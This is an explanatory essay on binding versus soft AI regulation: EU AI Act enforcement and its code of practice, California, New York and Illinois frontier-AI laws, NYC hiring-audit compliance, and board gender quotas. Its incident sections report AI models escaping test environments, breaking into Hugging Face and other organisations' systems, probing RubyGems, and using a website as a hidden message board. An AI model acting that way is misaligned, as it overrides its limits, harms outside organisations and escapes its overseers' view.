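The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market, must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk.

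The Act leaves much of the detail open. For example, it requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

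The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency:** a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright:** promises to follow robots.txt when crawling the web, to limit output that infringes copyright and to handle complaints.
- **Safety and security:** a safety framework with measurable risk levels and a report on each model. This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs can cite its adherence to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, which only a formal European standard can give.

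In the earlier example of browsing records, the firm with the most to lose could avoid any penalty by never promising anything. A company can't do that here, because the fine is for breaking the Act. Staying out of the code changes only how the company has to prove its compliance. Signing therefore saves a company money when meeting the code's extra requirements costs less than building and defending a separate case. The Commission had also warned that non-signatories might face more requests for information.

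### Who signed and who refused

The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Many of the others were small companies with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, so the most demanding chapter required nothing of them. No Chinese developer was on the first list.

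Google signed the code while complaining that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. A company with those doubts could have ignored the code if no statute had backed it.

Meta rejected the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, added that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does supply detail that the Act leaves out, as it is meant to. The Act doesn't mention robots.txt by name or set a five-day limit for anything. A company that rejects the code still has to work out for itself how to comply with the Act, and persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to accept its approach.

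xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright chapter "clearly over-reach". The chapter it accepted is the longest, but xAI had already drafted a safety framework by then, whereas the copyright chapter would have restricted the text it could collect for training. On transparency and copyright, xAI is in the same legal position as Meta.

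### Four months of enforcement

The duties were binding for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

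The European Commission had said it would still start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers where those fell short. The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

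The requests covered safety and copyright. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was asking some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the copyright questions went to the larger group. Virkkunen said these were developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

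The questions a company had to answer therefore depended more on its type of model and how it had cooperated so far than on whether it had signed the code. Some developers of advanced models got no safety questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Signatories probably had more of that contact, which would be an indirect reward for signing.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a company to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires non-signatories to comply with its own provisions, not with the code's chapters. If Mätzler is right about the AI Office's approach, the code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it, much as EDPB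 guidelines have for websites that never agreed to them.

Pressure then shifted to two signatories. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into three outside organisations' systems during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

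By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. In November it also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

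On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has yet paid a fine under these rules.

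Any fine may depend on an exemption. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers a model that escapes from a closed test into the real world. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face case was a released product available in Europe, which makes the exemption harder to rely on.

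### Did signing change anything?

It is easy to count who has signed the code, but there is little evidence that shows whether signatories follow it. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing it. The Commission knows more than anyone outside the companies, but it promoted the code and has an interest in its success. Outsiders can't easily check, because signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Seoul pledge to publish a framework was much easier to check.

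Three civil society groups complain in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used.

The training-data summary provides one public test, though it tests the statute more than the code. Euractiv reports that in the year before enforcement, many developers published only cursory summaries or none. Some may have lawfully omitted them, because the deadline for models released before August 2025 is August 2027. Still, a binding duty with no chance of a fine seems to have produced patchy results, as the inequality would predict.

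OpenAI provides the best example of a signatory changing its conduct. In September 2026, days after independent researchers had revealed another incident, it announced an internal framework for faster reporting of its models' unexpected actions. The Commission had warned developers that month to take incident reporting seriously. But OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists and its current and former employees, so the warning may have had little to do with the decision.

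Signing also didn't clearly separate careful companies from careless ones. Borak mentions hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, and from Meta, which didn't. Three companies are too few to support a comparison, and a company that watches its models closely will find more incidents to disclose.

### Marking AI-generated content

A separate EU code covers the marking of AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in content their AI systems generate, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The code sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

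That is about seven times as many as first signed the general-purpose code. The marking rules apply to far more companies, including those that build products on someone else's model. Marking also requires little extra work from developers that already do it. Companies scored best on the similar White House commitment well before the European rules applied. OpenAI, which signed the new code, combines a standard for labelling a file's origin with an invisible watermark, and has extended the system to audio (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

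Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so it is too early to measure adherence. Enforcement may also vary, because the AI Office covers a system only if its provider also supplies the underlying model, or if the system is built into one of the largest platforms or search engines. National authorities handle the rest, and by March only eight EU countries had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement. A small signatory that builds on another company's model may therefore be much less likely than OpenAI to be fined.

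### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and bans false or misleading statements about how well a company follows its framework.

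New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

| | EU: AI Act with the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Summary only, where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it | Expected of signatories | Legally required | Legally required |
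| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws but goes further on verification. Large frontier developers will need an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

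These laws require large developers to have a framework, which the Seoul pledge left to each company to decide. They regulate the framework's contents much less. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it protects its model weights, but the company decides where each threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it.

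### The cost of a precise promise

If a state fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, the company that promised the most runs the greatest risk of a fine. Suppose two developers both plan to test new models for 30 days. One writes "at least 30 days" in its framework, and the other writes "for as long as appropriate". Both are in a hurry and stop after 20 days. Only the first has broken its framework. Its lawyers will probably advise it to write "at least ten days" next time, even if it still intends to test for 30. Published promises would then become vaguer and fall below what companies actually do, so readers would learn less from them.

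The fine is too small to explain much of this. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Its lawyers probably worry more about a finding that it broke the law, which customers, investors and people suing the company could cite.

Fortune reported an early example in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Clearer wording would have given OpenAI less room to argue, whichever reading is right.

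Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company set ambitious voluntary goals without risking a fine for missing them. It also means that the law may not cover the promises outsiders care about most. For example, the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February was in the voluntary policy.

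SB 53 does have some protection against vagueness. A company can lawfully weaken a promise in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements also limits how far a company can advertise strict safety while promising little in its framework.

The European design deals with the problem more directly because the Act itself, not the company's own framework, imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk. A vague framework is therefore no defence if the AI Office finds a provider's precautions inadequate. But the AI Office needs the staff and access to judge those precautions itself, which is harder than checking whether a company tested for 30 days.

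Illinois's audits could help or make things worse. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily, just as companies with unambitious goals could pass Responsible Care's audits. Audits may also lead companies to promise less, as platforms apparently did under the EU's disinformation code.

### What the reporting duties delivered

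The Hugging Face incident was an early test of whether governments learn anything from mandatory reports that they wouldn't learn otherwise. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July 2026, without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office.

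Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to 高. If so, the formal report came no earlier than the blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report after learning that their model was involved, so whether OpenAI met the deadline depends on when it learned this.

OpenAI did not report two other incidents. In May, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library, and independent researchers made this public in September. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. In the other incident, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests OpenAI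 may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

The Act's definition can defensibly be read narrowly, because it covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Misusing a website as a message board may not qualify. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

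The AI Office received a formal report on only one of these three incidents, the one involving Hugging Face, which the victim had already disclosed. The reporting duty would have been more useful for RubyGems, where the public knew nothing for about four months. The Hugging Face report may have contained details that OpenAI left out of its public account, but the Commission still sent two rounds of questions asking for more information.

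California's law probably required even less. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that kill or injure people or that involve a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurt nobody would be hard to fit into any of these categories. New York's 72-hour deadline was not yet in force, and a shorter deadline makes no difference to an incident outside the definition.

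## Do binding rules achieve more?

California's reporting duty doesn't cover incidents outside the law's definition. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar gap, and employers decide for themselves whether the definition applies. The New York law is a good test of the common assumption among critics of soft law that companies obey binding rules. The evidence so far is mixed. Global Privacy Control did far better than Do Not Track, and France's compulsory nanomaterial register did far better than the voluntary ones, but most websites still break some part of the EU's cookie rules.

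### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. Since July 2023, employers that use it have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the number.

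Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job seeker would, about four months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".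 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and their sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues also found little in a much longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They searched for more than a year and had found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no public register, so nobody knows how many audits they missed.

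The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low ratio could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, while a full year of daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500. An employer with a bad audit may therefore find it cheaper to withhold it and break the law, especially if nobody is likely to check.

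For the first two years, hardly any employers published the audits required by New York City's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. These companies were presumably more willing to comply than most, since they had at least published audits.

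Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and seldom asked the city's technology experts whether the law covered a tool. The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because applicants can't report software they don't know about.

The law did affect hiring at one employer, which told the researchers that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unknown whether applicants there faced less discrimination as a result, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that bias.

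Employers could, in effect, treat Local Law 144 as a voluntary code, and those with the worst results had the most reason not to take part. Better enforcement would only partly solve this problem. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, and a new commissioner who came from the FTC and takes an interest in algorithmic decisions. But an inspector still has to establish how much weight a manager gave to a score. Wright and colleagues would instead have the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and require employers to file audits in a common register.

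### Women on company boards

Outside technology, company boards offer a side-by-side comparison of hard and soft law. Faced with a shortage of women directors, some European governments set binding quotas, some relied on soft measures such as governance codes and voluntary targets, and some did nothing. In 2024 women held 39.6% of board seats at the largest listed companies in countries with quotas, 33.8% in countries with soft measures and 17% in countries that had taken no action, according to EU Reporter's *Gender equality* (2025).

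On these figures, soft measures achieve most of what quotas do. But governments chose their approach partly in response to existing conditions. Sweden and Finland had many women directors before most of Europe paid attention to the issue. This made a quota seem less necessary there, and it also raises the average for soft measures. Countries that took no action may be those where companies were least interested in change.

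Changes over time are more informative. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) finds that between 2003 and 2021 the share of women on company boards rose faster in countries with quotas than in those with only soft measures. It rose very little where governments did nothing. The table compares five countries. The quota dates come from *Progress on gender equality is most notable on company boards* and the latest shares from *Gender balance in business and finance 2025*, both by EIGE, the EU's gender equality agency. The 2010 figures are rounded, and the method of counting boards differs slightly between the two years.

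| Country | National approach | Women on boards, 2010 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Quota adopted in 2011 | 5% | 45.0% |
| France | Quota adopted in 2011 | 12% | 46.5% |
| Ireland | Voluntary targets | 8% | 40.3% |
| Finland | Governance code | 26% | 39.3% |
| Sweden | Governance code | 26% | 37.9% |

Italy and France started far behind the Nordic countries and overtook them, which is hard to explain without the quotas. But Ireland gained about 32 percentage points, nearly as many as France, with targets set by a government-backed business group in 2019 rather than a quota. Irish companies could also expect a binding rule, since the EU adopted a directive in 2022 that requires large listed companies to reach 40% women among non-executive directors, or 33% among all directors, by June 2026.

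The quotas changed little beyond what they covered. Most apply to non-executive directors, who supervise a company without running it. In Italy, women hold 45% of all board seats but only 7.4% of the executive ones. Since 2012, the share of women across the EU has grown by 1.7 percentage points a year among non-executives and 0.6 among executives. EIGE suggests that the lack of legislation may partly explain the slower growth among executives, though it has no specific evidence for this.

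Compliance is easier to check for boards than for hiring software, and that difference probably matters more than the size of any fine. Anyone can count the women on a board from a company's annual report, and a listed company can't claim that it has no board. But New York's employers could say, truthfully or not, that they had no hiring software to audit.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act treats software for sorting CVs as high-risk, along with AI used in exams, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so it will eventually regulate the same kind of product as New York's law. Its main duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

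| Stage | Date | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| First eight bans apply | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2028 | 7.3 |

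Soft law is much faster than binding rules. The White House secured its first pledges four months after the release of GPT-4, and experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models in about nine months. With binding law, even a single city took around three and a half years, including two delays, to get from a bill on hiring software to enforcement.

AI changed a great deal while the EU was legislating. When the Commission published its draft in April 2021, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which wrote passable paragraphs and was open only to approved users. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The draft classified AI by use and contained no duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them halfway through. By July 2026, a month before the Commission could enforce those duties, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

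These comparisons somewhat overstate soft law's speed, because they measure the time until companies sign a pledge but the time until they must comply with a law. Six of the 20 companies that made the Seoul pledge had still published no safety framework 19 months after the summit. The European code was also quick to write because the Act had already set companies' obligations, and the code's drafters only had to say how to meet them.

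The latest delay was partly a failure of soft law. The EU postponed the high-risk duties largely because the voluntary technical standards that would help companies meet them weren't ready. That left companies that wanted to comply early with little to follow. The European Commission's main stopgap is the AI Pact, which its *AI Act* describes as a voluntary initiative inviting companies to meet the key obligations ahead of time.

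The directive on company boards took longer still. The Commission proposed it in 2012, and a Spanish MEP complained to Euronews that member states had blocked it for ten years. In December 2025, a year after the deadline, a quarter of member states had still not written it into national law. The delay did less damage to the rule itself, because company boards changed little between 2012 and 2026.

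### Other costs of binding rules

A legislature that acts early may also base its rules on the wrong thing. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, for example, counts the calculations used to train a model, but better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer. Legislators planned for this by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, also added a ninth banned practice, covering apps that generate fake nude images of real people. The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which is roughly as long as it takes to write a code of practice. But reopening a statute gives its opponents another chance to weaken it, and the Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months.

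Binding rules burden small companies more because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on size. If compliance takes one lawyer and one engineer, their salaries are a much greater burden for a company with 10 employees than for one with 10,000. Janssen, Kesler and other economists estimated in 2022 that the GDPR drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's app store and halved launches of new ones. Some of those apps may have depended on careless use of personal data, in which case their exit was partly what the law intended. The better approach is to exempt small companies, as the boards directive does and as California does by applying its main AI duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Exemptions also carry a risk, because a small developer can still build a dangerous model.

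Companies may also move out of a law's reach. Norway was the first country to impose a gender quota for company boards, with full enforcement from 2008, and Bøhren and Staubo found that half of the companies exposed to it switched to a legal form it didn't cover. Later researchers have disputed how far the quota caused this. A legislature can make escape harder by regulating what a company sells rather than where it is based. The AI Act applies to any model on the EU market, so a developer in California can avoid it only by giving up European customers. Most companies would lose a lot by doing that, though Meta did withhold some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. New York City has much less leverage, because it can regulate local employers but not the distant software companies that build their hiring tools.

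### Does soft law delay legislation or prepare it?

American privacy law is a well-documented case of delay. In July 1999 the FTC told Congress that legislation on online privacy was not yet appropriate, because the industry was making progress in regulating itself. Its survey in early 2000 found that only 20% of a random sample of busy websites followed, even in part, all four of the agency's basic principles: telling visitors about data collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. That May the commissioners voted three to two to ask for a law.

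By then Congress was becoming less likely to pass a privacy law. It didn't act, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman dropped the agency's request for one. Self-regulation was directly responsible for only ten months of the delay, and Congress might have done nothing in 1999 either. But political interest was high during those months, and no general federal privacy law had passed by 2018, when California passed its own.

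The voluntary safety frameworks of AI developers gave California both a model for a binding law and evidence that one was needed. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and the Seoul pledge led more developers to do the same. In September 2025, California made frameworks compulsory for large developers through SB 53. The legislature found that major developers already published them voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

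It may also have made SB 53 less demanding. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 leaves most decisions about such precautions to the developers, which probably made it easier to pass.
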